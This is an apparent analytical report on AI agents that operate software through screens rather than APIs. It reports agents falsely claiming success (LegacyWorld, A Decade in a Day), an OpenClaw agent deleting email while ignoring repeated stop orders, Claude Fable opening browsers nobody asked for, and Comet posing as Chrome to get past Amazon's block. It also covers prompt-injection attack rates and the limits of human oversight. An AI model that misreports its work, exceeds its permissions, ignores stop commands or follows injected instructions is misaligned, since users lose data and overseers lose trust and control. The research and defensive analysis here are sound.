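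Both AI models did better on the newest release of all six programs than on the oldest. The largest gains were in QGIS, where DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate rose from 41% to 69% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 33% to 65%. In the slide editor, the two models gained 18 and 19 percentage points. A task counted as a success if any of three attempts passed, so a firm that ran each task once would see lower rates.

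One QGIS task shows where the gains came from. The agent had to colour a map of countries by GDP, using bands of equal width. In the old release it needed to build eleven bands through many poorly documented calls, and it failed after 33 turns and reading 662,000 tokens. The new release has an operation that makes all the bands from a single width, and the same agent finished in 11 turns with 36,000 tokens.

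QGIS's developers added that operation for human programmers, so owners may be unintentionally making their software easier for agents to use when they update it. Another possible explanation is that the models saw more code for recent releases in training. Keeping the tasks fixed does not rule this out, but examples like the map suggest that the interfaces did matter.

New releases did little to stop the agent from reporting that it had finished when the saved file was wrong, which happened in 581 runs. Some programs let an agent change a setting without offering an equally direct way to read it back. QGIS, for example, has a call that sets the angle of a map symbol but no matching call that returns it.

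The researchers then built a system that writes new commands for an installed program without altering the program. The system searches the running program for operations and settings, tries each one, saves and reopens the file, and keeps the command only if the change is still there. Where possible, it pairs a command that changes a setting with one that reads that setting. It can also combine steps that recur in several requests into one command, such as one that makes a printed map with a title, legend and scale bar. Generating the basic commands took between 17 and 36 hours per program.

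The team tested these commands on 368 tasks, having added a spreadsheet program and the image editor GIMP.

| Interface | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's own SDK | 68.5% | 61.4% | About 85,000 |
| Commands made by *CLI-Anything* | 17.4% | 15.8% | 67,000 |
| New basic commands | 72.3% | 64.9% | About 23,000 |
| New basic and combined commands | 74.5% | 67.4% | About 22,000 |

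The basic commands raised success by 3.8 and 3.5 points, or only 13 or 14 more tasks out of 368. The 73% fall in token use is much larger and probably matters more to a firm that pays for tokens. When the researchers told the agent not to use the commands that read settings back, success fell from 72.3% to 60.3%, so a good part of the benefit came from letting the agent check its work.

The evidence that the combined commands help is weaker. The team made them from tasks that agents had already solved, then tested them on a set that included those tasks. On 110 tasks not used to make the commands, successes rose from 64 to 67.

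The new commands also did worse than the SDK in two programs. In FreeCAD, DeepSeek's success rate fell from 96.8% with the SDK to 77.4% with the new commands, partly because FreeCAD operations often need other parts of the design to exist already, and the system rejected commands that failed when it tried them alone.

All eight programs are open-source and already had an SDK. The study therefore shows that a user can improve on an owner's machine interface without the owner's help, but not that a user can create one for a closed program that exposes only its screen. A vendor that builds for agents will usually have to keep the screen as well. In *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026) predict that software will become a collection of operations for agents to combine, with screens used mainly for supervision, debugging and unusual cases. Their paper is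 a design proposal without data, and it acknowledges that many systems will have to serve both people and agents.

### Amazon and the Comet shopping agent

The best-documented attempt to keep an agent out is Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter to Perplexity's chief executive, sets out Amazon's complaint. Amazon first objected in November 2024, when Perplexity was placing customers' orders through accounts that Perplexity managed, and Perplexity agreed to stop. In August 2025 Amazon found Comet operating in customers' own accounts and, according to Kaba, identifying itself as Google Chrome. Amazon put up a technical block, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around it.

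Kaba argues that Comet may miss the best price or delivery option, citing a case in which it did not offer to add a product to a delivery already on its way. The letter also warns that attackers could take control of the assistant, and demands that Comet identify itself and respect Amazon's decisions about agents. Amazon publicly compared this arrangement to food delivery apps, which work with restaurants that have agreed to take part.

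Perplexity replied that Amazon cared more about showing people adverts and sponsored results (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) also suggested that advertising revenue might be a motive. Nobody outside Amazon can tell how much it mattered, since a shop with no adverts could still object to a badly behaved agent. But if the revenue argument is right, we would expect an owner like Amazon to block agents.

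Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, primarily under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of customers' accounts while the case continued. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled that order.

The appeal depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser does. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and that the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. Because the assistant is a tool and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's,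 the judges concluded that the user is the one who accesses Amazon. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the Act could make people criminals merely for using an AI browser.

Perplexity compared the assistant to Safari filling in a customer's address at checkout, but Amazon pointed out that Perplexity had also likened it to an efficient human shopper. The judges did not choose between these comparisons and expressly declined to set general rules for AI agents (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). A court might well treat an agent differently if it ran its browser in an AI company's data centre, because the agent would then contact Amazon's servers directly.

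Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest request (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), so Comet can keep shopping at Amazon for now. The case has gone back to the district court. The appeals court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the hacking claims.

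EFF, a digital rights group critical of Amazon's position, warned that the district court's approach would affect more than shopping, because a company could turn research it disliked into a crime by sending the researcher a letter. For example, an academic who sets up test accounts to check a housing site for discrimination could be at risk. Amazon's defenders can answer that without some legal backing, a software owner can keep agents out only as long as its technical defences hold.

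### Contracts, bot detection and signed requests

Owners can still use contract law to try to keep agents out. Amazon's terms prohibit "data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools", and the appeals court noted that its ruling does not prevent Amazon from enforcing private terms. LinkedIn had earlier succeeded with a contract claim against the data company hiQ. The Ninth Circuit accepted hiQ's argument that collecting public LinkedIn profiles was not hacking, but a district court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. Ropes & Gray reports that the dispute ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

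It is harder to use a contract to keep an agent out when the agent belongs to a customer. Amazon could close the accounts of people who shop with Comet, but it would lose their orders. In the earlier example, the shop gains only if enough of the customers who use an agent give it up and stay.

Owners can also try to detect agents by looking for clicks that come too fast or too regularly, limiting requests, or setting puzzles that are hard for software. These methods work less well when an agent runs in the customer's own browser, with the customer's saved login and internet address, and they should become less effective as agents get better at using screens. A website could remove the labels that help agents find buttons, but blind customers' screen readers depend on the same labels.

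The simplest way for an agent to identify itself is with the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends with each request to give its name and version. Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise its assistant. Any program can send a false string, so it only helps sites recognise agents that send a true one.

Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard backed by the network company Cloudflare, uses signatures to identify agents. The agent's operator signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a public key the operator has published. Another program cannot impersonate the agent without the secret key. OpenAI has signed requests from its ChatGPT agent in a similar way since 2025. Identification may also help people oversee agents, but it does not solve the website owner's problem by itself, because an operator that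 expects a website to block its agent has good reason not to sign. Operators have more reason to sign when websites offer known agents benefits such as faster access or fewer puzzles.

### Narrow tools or broader agents?

In the cost model, cheaper integration leaves fewer tasks for which a computer-use agent is the cheapest choice. Machine interfaces could therefore bring back narrow tools, such as a short program that enters the clinic's follow-up dates.

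MCP servers also make general agents more useful. The Agentic AI Foundation gives the example of someone who asks ChatGPT to help prepare for a meeting. For that one request, the assistant may check the calendar, look for recent messages and emails, and read documents from an online drive. Each new MCP server lets the same agent do more without the user having to buy another tool.

The growth in ChatGPT's tool calls is evidence that people are using machine interfaces with a general assistant, but it is poor evidence that narrow tools are losing, because MCP statistics don't count short programs that call an API directly. A fair test would count both kinds of use after the same vendor opened an interface. The most likely outcome, though this is a guess, is the split between frequent and rare tasks that the cost model predicted, with narrow programs and general agents using the same commands.

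Interfaces made for machines seem to help general agents too, which complicates the generality claim. Blocking agents may do more to favor narrow tools. If every large website blocked other companies' agents and offered only its own, a customer would end up with one assistant for shopping, another for travel and a third for banking.

### Could agents keep old software alive?

An agent that can use an old system's screens removes one reason to replace the system. Suppose a hospital spends $200,000 a year on manual retyping and $100,000 on maintaining its old system. A new system that costs $1 million and ends both expenses pays for itself in a little over three years. If an agent does the retyping for $50,000 a year, the new system saves only $150,000 a year and takes nearly seven years to pay for itself, so the hospital might reasonably put off buying it.

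AI could also make the new system cheaper. If coding agents halved the price to $500,000, it would again pay for itself in a little over three years. Which effect is larger will vary. These figures are invented to show the mechanism; to measure the real effect, researchers would have to compare how soon similar organisations replaced the same system with and without agents.

The evidence is mixed on whether automating old screens discourages organisations from changing the software. The European utility with 300 robots still went ahead with its new ERP system. But the university's bot broke when the student system changed, and that risk gives an organisation a reason to avoid updates. A computer-use agent is less likely to break, so it should discourage small screen changes less, though it may make a full replacement seem less urgent.

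The QGIS results suggest a new reason to upgrade. If a firm's agent succeeds on 69% of tasks with the new release and 41% with the old one, delaying the upgrade means the agent fails at tasks it could have completed. This applies to software with a programming interface. Newer graphical interfaces are less certain to help agents in the same way.

Agents may also make it easier to leave a vendor. Rothschild and colleagues describe a taxpayer who stays with the same adviser to avoid explaining her finances again, and an assistant that already has her financial details could remove that obstacle. Clinics often stay with their record program for a similar reason, because moving thousands of patients' records is slow and the vendor may offer no good way to export them. An agent that can read every chart on the screen could copy them into a competitor's program. That would give the vendor a new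 reason to block agents, even if it charged by the seat and sold no advertising.

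## What can go wrong when an agent acts through channels made for people?

An agent that can read every chart on the clinic's screen could send one to a stranger, or change the wrong one. According to the access claim, such dangers arise because the agent inherits the access of the person it replaces. A danger comes from the interface if it disappears when the same agent uses an API instead of the screen, and from the agent's generality if it disappears when a narrow bot uses the same screen.

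### Instructions hidden in a fax

When the clinic's agent starts work, its AI model receives the staff's request, the harness's standing instructions and a screenshot of the latest fax as one long input. Developers train the model to follow the staff's instructions and treat the fax as information, but nothing in the model's design guarantees that it will. An ordinary program can get this guarantee from a database by sending a command with a placeholder for the patient's name and supplying the name separately. The database then never runs the name as a command, whatever it contains. Language models have no equivalent separation, so the model may follow instructions written in the fax, which is called prompt injection.

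*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) compares aiming for a model that is always helpful and harmless to aiming for software that is. It argues that decades of work on computer security show this aim is not enough. Before building a system, developers should work out what an attacker could realistically do.

Fetching the fax through an API would not remove the danger, because the hidden text would still reach the model. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an attacker take a company's data without the user doing anything. Copilot was reading emails and documents directly rather than operating a screen. Microsoft fixed the flaw in 2025 and said it had not affected any customers.

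Using a screen probably makes an agent easier to attack. An API can return a single field, while a screenshot includes whatever is visible, such as an advert or the preview of a new email. A screenshot also mixes the program's own labels with text from outsiders, whereas an API can deliver the outside text in a separate field, so the harness can mark it as untrusted or keep it from the model.

An agent's generality matters more for what an attacker can do through it. The model in NYU's system can only return a follow-up date, so hidden text in a fax could at worst produce a wrong date. A browser agent can open web addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files, and Anthropic warns that an attacker who influences the agent can exploit all of these abilities.

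### How often the attacks succeed

In August 2025 the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). AI companies have since published a good deal of data from tests in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, and the testers count how often the agent follows them.

| AI model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
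|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Browser, with an attacker that adapts over 100 attempts | 8.0%, or 1.4% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Computer use, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Computer use, one attempt | 0.43% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Browser | 0.68% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | Instructions in outside content | About 2.9% |

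The Opus 4.5 figures come from Anthropic, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the Opus 5 result from The Decoder. The Mythos Preview figures come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on that model's system card. The GPT-6 Sol figure comes from Cross and assumes that the reported 97.13% is the share of attacks the model resisted. Anthropic and OpenAI use different attacks, so the table is a better guide to Anthropic's progress than to how the two companies compare.

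Models have become much better at resisting injection. In computer use, the success rate for a single injection attempt fell by a factor of about 40 between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. Anthropic says that the largest safety gains in Opus 5, which anyone could use, were in resisting injection across coding, computer use and browser use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. Cheaper models are improving too. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the improvement in Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work. This matters to a clinic that chooses a cheap model to save money on each run.

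Attacks can still work even when a test records a score of zero. An attack that succeeds 2.3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of never succeeding in 129 independent scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection.

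A low success rate is less reassuring when attackers can try repeatedly. If GPT-6 Sol follows 2.9% of hidden instructions and each attempt is independent, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding within 24 attempts. Against Opus 4.6 working through a screen, the success rate rose from 17.8% on the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, an attacker would almost certainly have succeeded within 25, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

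Nearly all the clinic's faxes come from honest specialists, so the risk per run is far lower than any of these rates, but even a small risk can be expensive. Cross cites an IBM estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. At that price, a one-in-a-million chance of a breach adds $5.89 to the expected cost of a run that cost $1 in the earlier model. A small clinic would probably lose less than the average, but it would find the loss harder to survive.

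VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a constrained coding environment, without safeguards, while the first attack on a GUI succeeded 17.8% of the time. This is consistent with the screen being the riskier channel, but the two settings differed in other ways, including what the agent was allowed to do. A fair test would put the same hidden text in an API field and in a screenshot, and give the agent the same actions in both.

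### More access than the task needs

The clinic's agent processes five faxes a day by changing one field in each of five charts, but the receptionist's login may also let it open all 2,000 patients' charts, send messages and cancel appointments. The clinic gave the receptionist this access because the job is varied. It relied on slow reading and the risk of dismissal, rather than software, to limit how many charts a receptionist would read out of curiosity. An agent could read all 2,000 in a day or so.

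An RPA bot with the same login has the same permissions but uses few of them. A fault might make it type a wrong date, but it would not cancel appointments unless somebody had written that step. The unused permissions are still a risk, because a thief who stole the bot's password could use them. The general agent adds another risk, because it chooses its own steps and might use those permissions harmfully itself.

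A general agent also tends to need an account with broader permissions. An account used for 50 different tasks needs every permission that any of the tasks requires, although each run needs only a few. Separate restricted accounts would avoid this, but only if the record program lets an administrator define such narrow roles.

An agent can have too much access even when it isn't given a screen to control. *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (Willison, 2026) describes how Willison gave Claude Fable 5, running in Claude Code, a screenshot of an unwanted scrollbar and asked it to look through the project's code for the cause. Willison left to do a chore and came back to see the agent opening a window in Willison's regular Firefox browser and going to the faulty page. It later opened Safari. Nobody had told it to use a browser, and Willison didn't think it could control one.

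Nothing bad happened, and looking at the page was a sensible way to find the fault. But a person's regular browser is often logged in to email and a bank. The agent had its access because it ran under Willison's account on his computer. It worked by typing commands, so replacing the screen with an API would not have changed that access.

### An agent deletes its user's email

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, lost control of a personal agent that was sorting her email. The agent was OpenClaw, which is open-source and which people typically run on their own computers and instruct through a messaging app. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and her messages to the agent.

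Yue asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the harness had to condense the earlier part of the conversation, and her instruction was lost. The agent then began moving emails to the bin, including everything older than 15 February that was not on a list to keep. At 6:01 Yue wrote "Do not do that". She told it to stop twice more in the next two minutes, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

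The agent had permission to delete emails, although its task was only to suggest deletions. Google's Gmail API offers read-only access, which would have blocked the delete commands regardless of what the agent had forgotten. Yue could have allowed deletion after approving the list. Neither prompt injection nor the screen explains what happened, because no attacker was involved and the agent used typed commands.

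This is the right kind of evidence for the access claim, but one case cannot show how common such accidents are. Yue used a machine interface and the accident still happened, but she could have given the agent read-only permission. She would not have had that option if the agent had been clicking through Gmail in a logged-in browser.

Some newer products keep passwords away from the agent. Google announced a personal agent called Gemini Spark in May 2026 and said users' credentials stay encrypted and never reach the agent directly. Each task runs in a new, isolated virtual machine, and a gateway checks the traffic for data that should not leave. These measures make it harder for an attacker to steal a password or a file, but they would not have saved Yue's email, because an agent can delete messages without seeing the password.

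Developers can also train models to be more careful. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it has been given. Such training makes an accident like Yue's less likely but doesn't rule it out, as a read-only permission does.

### Half-finished forms and false reports of success

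Registering a new patient in a clinic's old record program might take three screens, each with its own Save button. If an agent stops after the second, the patient's record has an address but no insurer. Databases can prevent this with a transaction, a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. An API can put the whole registration in one transaction, but an agent using the screens has to save each one separately.

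*LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, August 2026) measured what agents leave behind in such programs. The study gave six agents 28 Windows workflows, such as adding a patient to a dental practice program, setting up payroll and exporting a report as a PDF. Experts in the relevant fields had confirmed that 18 of these represented real work. The rest were simpler, such as saving a file in Notepad. Seventeen of the 28 workflows were meant to change something, and the others only involved looking something up or opening a program.

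Each run started on a fresh virtual machine and could last up to 15 minutes. A program recorded the state of the relevant files and databases before and after the run, and compared the changes with those the task allowed, without using the agent's report. The researchers sorted each run into one of four classes, depending on whether the agent reported success and whether the result was acceptable. The table shows the number of tasks in each class when the agents had step-by-step instructions written by experts.

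| Agent | Completed correctly | Failed without damage | Reported success, but the result was wrong | Failed and left damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 2 | 24 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 27 | 0 | 0 |

Opus 4.6 completed 78.6% of the tasks correctly and had a bad outcome in 10.7%. Kimi K2.5 completed 42.9% correctly and had a bad outcome in 35.7%. GPT-5.4 completed 3.6% and did no damage, but this is weak evidence that it is careful, because an agent that achieves almost nothing has few chances to do damage. GPT-5.4 passed 59.1% of the tasks through the screen in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, so it may have worked badly with the harness in this study.

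False reports of success were a bigger problem than half-finished changes. The agent reported success in 19 of the 24 bad outcomes and admitted failure in only five. Some of those 19 were wrong answers rather than wrong records, because a run also counted as bad if the agent returned, for example, the wrong patient number.

In one run, the agent was asked to add a new patient to DSWin, the dental program. It reported success and returned a plausible record with personal and insurance details, but the database contained the insurance number 4212505 instead of 1234567890. In a real practice, such a mistake might go unnoticed until the insurer rejected a bill.

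A transaction would not have helped, because the agent saved the whole record with one wrong value. An API that required ten digits would have rejected the number, but an on-screen form can run the same check. Agents also report false successes when they work through code, as they did in 581 runs in *A Decade in a Day*. The evidence for a danger specific to the screen is therefore weaker than the argument about atomicity suggests.

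A false success can cost much more than an honest failure. Suppose an honest failure costs $3, because a clerk then does the job by hand, and a false success or other bad outcome costs $30. Failures and mistakes would then cost an average of $3.54 a run with Opus 4.6 and $11.36 with Kimi K2.5, compared with $3 for having the clerk do every task. On these assumptions the clinic would do better without either agent, even though Opus 4.6 gets nearly four-fifths of the tasks right.

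Reintjes and colleagues also tried instructions that an AI model had written after watching a recording of an expert doing the task. With these instructions, Opus 4.6 completed only 50.0% of the tasks, but its rate of bad outcomes stayed at 10.7%. Nearly all the extra failures were harmless. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern.

Each agent attempted each task once, so a difference of one or two tasks between agents means little. All six models are also out of date. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared in November. Current agents would probably complete more of these workflows, but a firm would need to check the saved records, as this study did, to know whether they also make fewer silent mistakes.

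APIs also have atomicity problems when a task involves more than one system. If the agent updates the clinic's record with one call and notifies the insurer with another, the first can succeed and the second fail. But an API is better when the agent can't tell whether a change went through. The agent can attach a unique reference to a request, and if the connection drops, it can resend the request with the same reference without creating a second patient record. An agent that presses Save again on a frozen screen may create a duplicate.

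### When the tools misreport the screen

An agent can also fail because the harness gives its model a false picture of the screen. UI-TARS-desktop, an open-source agent, typed a greeting in WhatsApp and then tried to click Send. Its transparent status window covered the button and received the click, so the message was never sent.

In *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (October 2026), Shao, Liu and colleagues collected 335 failures of this kind from 40 open-source agents. The agent did something wrong in 86.6% of them, and in 119 cases no crash or error revealed it. Some of the causes are mundane. One agent always gave its model a screen size of 1920 by 1080 pixels, whatever the real size. Another scrolled 500 pixels when the model specified 200.

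A wrong or incomplete understanding of the screen caused 26.3% of the failures. Outdated feedback caused another 18.2%. For example, the agent cua reported that a key press had succeeded before the computer had redrawn the screen, so the model's next screenshot still showed the old state. An agent using an API would avoid many of these problems, because a well-designed API returns a definite result instead of a screenshot to interpret.

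The other 55.5% happened because the software let the agent take its next step without checking that it made sense. Many of these failures have little to do with screens. In 63% of the agents, the software sometimes could not interpret the action the model had requested. In 48%, it could collect more text than the model could read. One browser agent could pass more than 530,000 tokens to a model with a limit of 128,000. An agent that works entirely through APIs can fail in the same ways. An inbox too large for the model led to the loss of Yue's emails.

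These percentages describe known failures, so they do not show how often an agent fails. Shao and colleagues confirmed 99 defects from about 2,000 problem reports, then searched the other agents for the same mistakes. This method favours defects that are easy to recognise. Most of the projects were less than a year old, and commercial products may have fewer basic faults.

Many of these failures are ordinary software engineering problems, so developers could remove them without waiting for a better AI model. The team wrote a program that looks for missing checks in an agent's code and tried it on 20 other agents with 112 known defects in total. It found 86 of the defects and raised 64 false alarms.

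Narrow tools have similar trouble with screens, as the Finnish company's billing bot did. But a script is likely to stop when something is missing, while a general agent may try something else.

### The receptionist's name in the log

If the clinic's agent saves a wrong insurance number while logged in as the receptionist, the record program will log the entry under the receptionist's name. The receptionist may get the blame, and the clinic cannot easily find the agent's other entries to check them. It also cannot shut the agent out without locking the receptionist out. HIPAA, the American health privacy law, requires a clinic to give each user a unique name or number so that it can track who did what, and an agent sharing a login defeats that purpose.

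The same confusion can arise within a single computer. Shao and colleagues describe an agent that pressed the Escape key to close a window. Another part of the same program treated the key press as the user's signal to stop and shut the agent down, because nothing marked it as the agent's. Websites have this problem when an agent works in a customer's browser, and Amazon had it when Comet identified itself as Chrome.

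An API does not solve this problem if the agent uses the receptionist's personal key, because the log still records the receptionist's name. Many APIs can record both the user and the program acting for that user, and an investigator needs to know who gave the instruction as well as what carried it out. The clinic could get most of this benefit without an API by giving the agent its own account in the software, although it may have to pay the vendor for another user.

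Shared logins also make the access claim harder to test. When an agent damages a record while logged in as an employee, the firm may count the damage as human error. Public reports are therefore likely to come from people like Yue, who watched the incident happen, and to leave out mistakes that nobody traced to an agent.

A narrow bot that uses an employee's login creates the same false entries, so the shared account causes them, not the agent's generality. But a narrow bot's actions are easier to reconstruct. If the receptionist's account exports a list of patients one night, the clinic can rule out a bot whose script has no export step, but it would need a separate record of a general agent's actions to rule out the agent.

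## Does the human interface make agents easier or harder to oversee?

Suppose the clinic lets its agent pay suppliers as well as enter follow-up dates. The office manager then has to notice a wrong payment, stop it in time and find out afterwards how it happened. An agent that uses the bank's website works on pages the manager already understands, while one that uses the bank's API leaves only lines of data. But software can check data far more easily than it can check clicks, and people who watch agents miss many of their mistakes.

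### Pages that staff already know

People need little training to oversee an agent that uses the same interface they do. A manager who has paid suppliers on a website can follow an agent there as it chooses a payee, types an amount and reaches the confirmation page. If the payee is wrong, the manager can take the mouse and correct it.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system built around this idea. It shows the user a plan they can edit, then displays the browser live while the agent works. The user can take over at any point and must approve irreversible actions.

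Microsoft's Copilot Studio also records each run, so a firm can replay it as a series of screenshots next to a log of each action's type, coordinates and time. If a strange number turns up in the accounts, someone can look for the step where the agent misread the page or clicked the wrong button. Microsoft does not say how often these replays help anyone find the fault.

Firms can also use their existing staff controls on agents. Microsoft's *Applying security fundamentals to AI* (2026) advises managers to think of an AI system as a very new and very junior person, and to decide when it must stop and check with someone. The clinic's bank may already offer separate logins, a daily spending limit, a list of approved payees and a second signature on large payments. All of these work on an agent that has its own login, without new software. So the cost claim may also apply to oversight, because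 keeping the human interface preserves the controls that came with it.

Screens can also be redesigned to suit both people and agents. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents*, from May 2026, proposes four guidelines. Important information should stay visible long enough for a screenshot to capture it. Controls should keep the same place and name. Every stage should have explicit buttons for going on, going back and recovering from a mistake. Instructions should be written as steps an agent can carry out. In one example, users of the original program had to drag an image to rotate it, and the new version added buttons for this.

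The researchers built pairs of document editors with the same functions. In each pair, one editor followed only the usual design advice, and the other also followed the new guidelines. The table shows the results with all four guidelines in place.

| Agent | Success, original screen | Success, new screen | Average time, original | Average time, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 13% | 59% | 129 seconds | 62 seconds |
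| OpenCUA | 12% | 54% | 224 seconds | 149 seconds |
| Agent-S3 | 21% | 61% | 280 seconds | 140 seconds |

These are large gains from changing only the software. But the researchers chose tasks that depended on the parts they had redesigned. The agents also used small AI models, so a stronger agent would probably gain less.

People also compared screenshots of the two versions, and mostly rated them equal for appearance, layout and ease of use. The experiment therefore shows that a screen can become much better for agents without becoming worse for people. Because the participants did not supervise an agent with either version, it does not show whether a supervisor would catch more errors on the improved screen. The change seems likely to help a little, since pressing a labelled button is easier to interpret than dragging between two points.

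### One payment by API and by screen

The clinic owes $1,840 to Northgate, an invented supplier, and someone tells the agent to pay the invoice.

Through an API, the agent first calls a command that lists unpaid invoices. It then calls a command such as "send money", with Northgate as the recipient and 1,840 as the amount. Before the bank receives this call, software outside the AI model can hold it and check that the agent has read the invoice list, that the recipient is Northgate, and that the amount matches an unpaid Northgate invoice. If the agent has written 18,400, the check fails and the payment does not go through.

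When the agent works through the screen, the same software receives a click at 640, 410, the typed characters "1840", and a click at 700, 520. The number could be an amount or a reference, and the last click could confirm the payment or cancel it. Zhu and Cai point out that a click's meaning depends on things such as the window's layout, the timing, which field is active and whether a notification has just appeared. A rule based only on coordinates can keep the agent off the bank's website altogether, but it cannot distinguish a right payment from a wrong one.

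The rule could instead use the accessibility data meant for screen readers. It could hold any press of a button named "Confirm payment" and read the payee and amount from the page. This is an improvement, but if the bank renames the button, the rule no longer matches it and lets the payment through. The clinic could block every button the rule does not match, but this would stop a lot of legitimate work.

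| Rule | Payment by API | Payment by screen |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice before paying | Software checks the order of the calls | Software has to recognise the invoice page |
| Pay only Northgate | Software compares the recipient | Software has to find the payee on the page |
| Pay the amount on the invoice | Software compares two numbers | Software has to find both numbers on the screen |
| Spend no more than $5,000 a day | The bank enforces it | The bank enforces it |
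| Get a second signature for a new payee | The bank enforces it | The bank enforces it |

The bank applies its own rules after the request arrives, so a good part of the clinic's protection is the same on either route. But if the agent uses the screen, the clinic can't add reliable rules of its own, such as checking a payment against an invoice the bank has never seen.

Some fraud would pass every check that compares the payment with the invoice. If a criminal sends a convincing Northgate invoice with different bank details, the recipient's name and the amount both match. The second signature for a new payee might catch it, if the bank treats a new account number as a new payee and the manager reads the request properly.

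### Staff controls at an agent's speed

Many controls on staff rely on people working slowly. Suppose a clerk may make payments of up to $500 without approval. At ten payments a day, the clerk can lose at most $5,000 before the manager checks the account that evening. An agent that makes 400 payments a day under the same rule could lose $200,000. A daily limit solves this if it covers all copies of the agent combined, since twenty copies with separate $5,000 limits could still spend $100,000 a day.

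Second signatures scale badly too. A manager who takes a minute to check each payment spends ten minutes a day on the clerk's work and nearly seven hours on the agent's. The manager will probably start to skim, or check only a sample. If four of the 400 payments are wrong and the manager checks 40 at random, the chance of seeing even one of the four is only about one in three. Reviewing only the unusual payments would be better, but software has to pick them out, which again is easier with an API call than with a click.

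Watching replays takes time as well. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged about 480 actions per OSWorld 2.0 task. A reviewer who spent three seconds on each action would need 24 minutes to review one task, a quarter of the time a person would typically take to do the task.

### How often people catch an agent's mistakes

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether people notice errors when they can watch a computer-use agent and take over. Twelve employees of a large technology company each ran three web tasks at the same time in Magentic-UI. The person and the agent together got a pizza order wrong in one of nine attempts, a list of tuna appetisers wrong in five of ten, and a comparison of aquarium ticket prices wrong in ten of twelve. These counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit a technical fault.

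In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. According to the agent's log, the cart held three items. The participant believed the log, even though the browser was in plain view and showed that the agent had added only two.

The team then designed a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people tested it and found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. This complicates the argument that screens help oversight, because following each step seems to have reassured people as much as it informed them. With so few participants, though, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

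People's ability to catch an agent's mistake depends heavily on whether the mistake is visible. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes made an error that caused the checks to fail, and sometimes introduced a defect that the checks did not detect. Participants readily spotted the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran general checks that could not reveal the problem or misread the evidence when they found it. In interviews beforehand, one regular AI user said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

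The wrong insurance number in the LegacyWorld study was also a silent defect, since the record looked normal. To notice the error, a person watching the screen would have had to compare ten digits with the original request.

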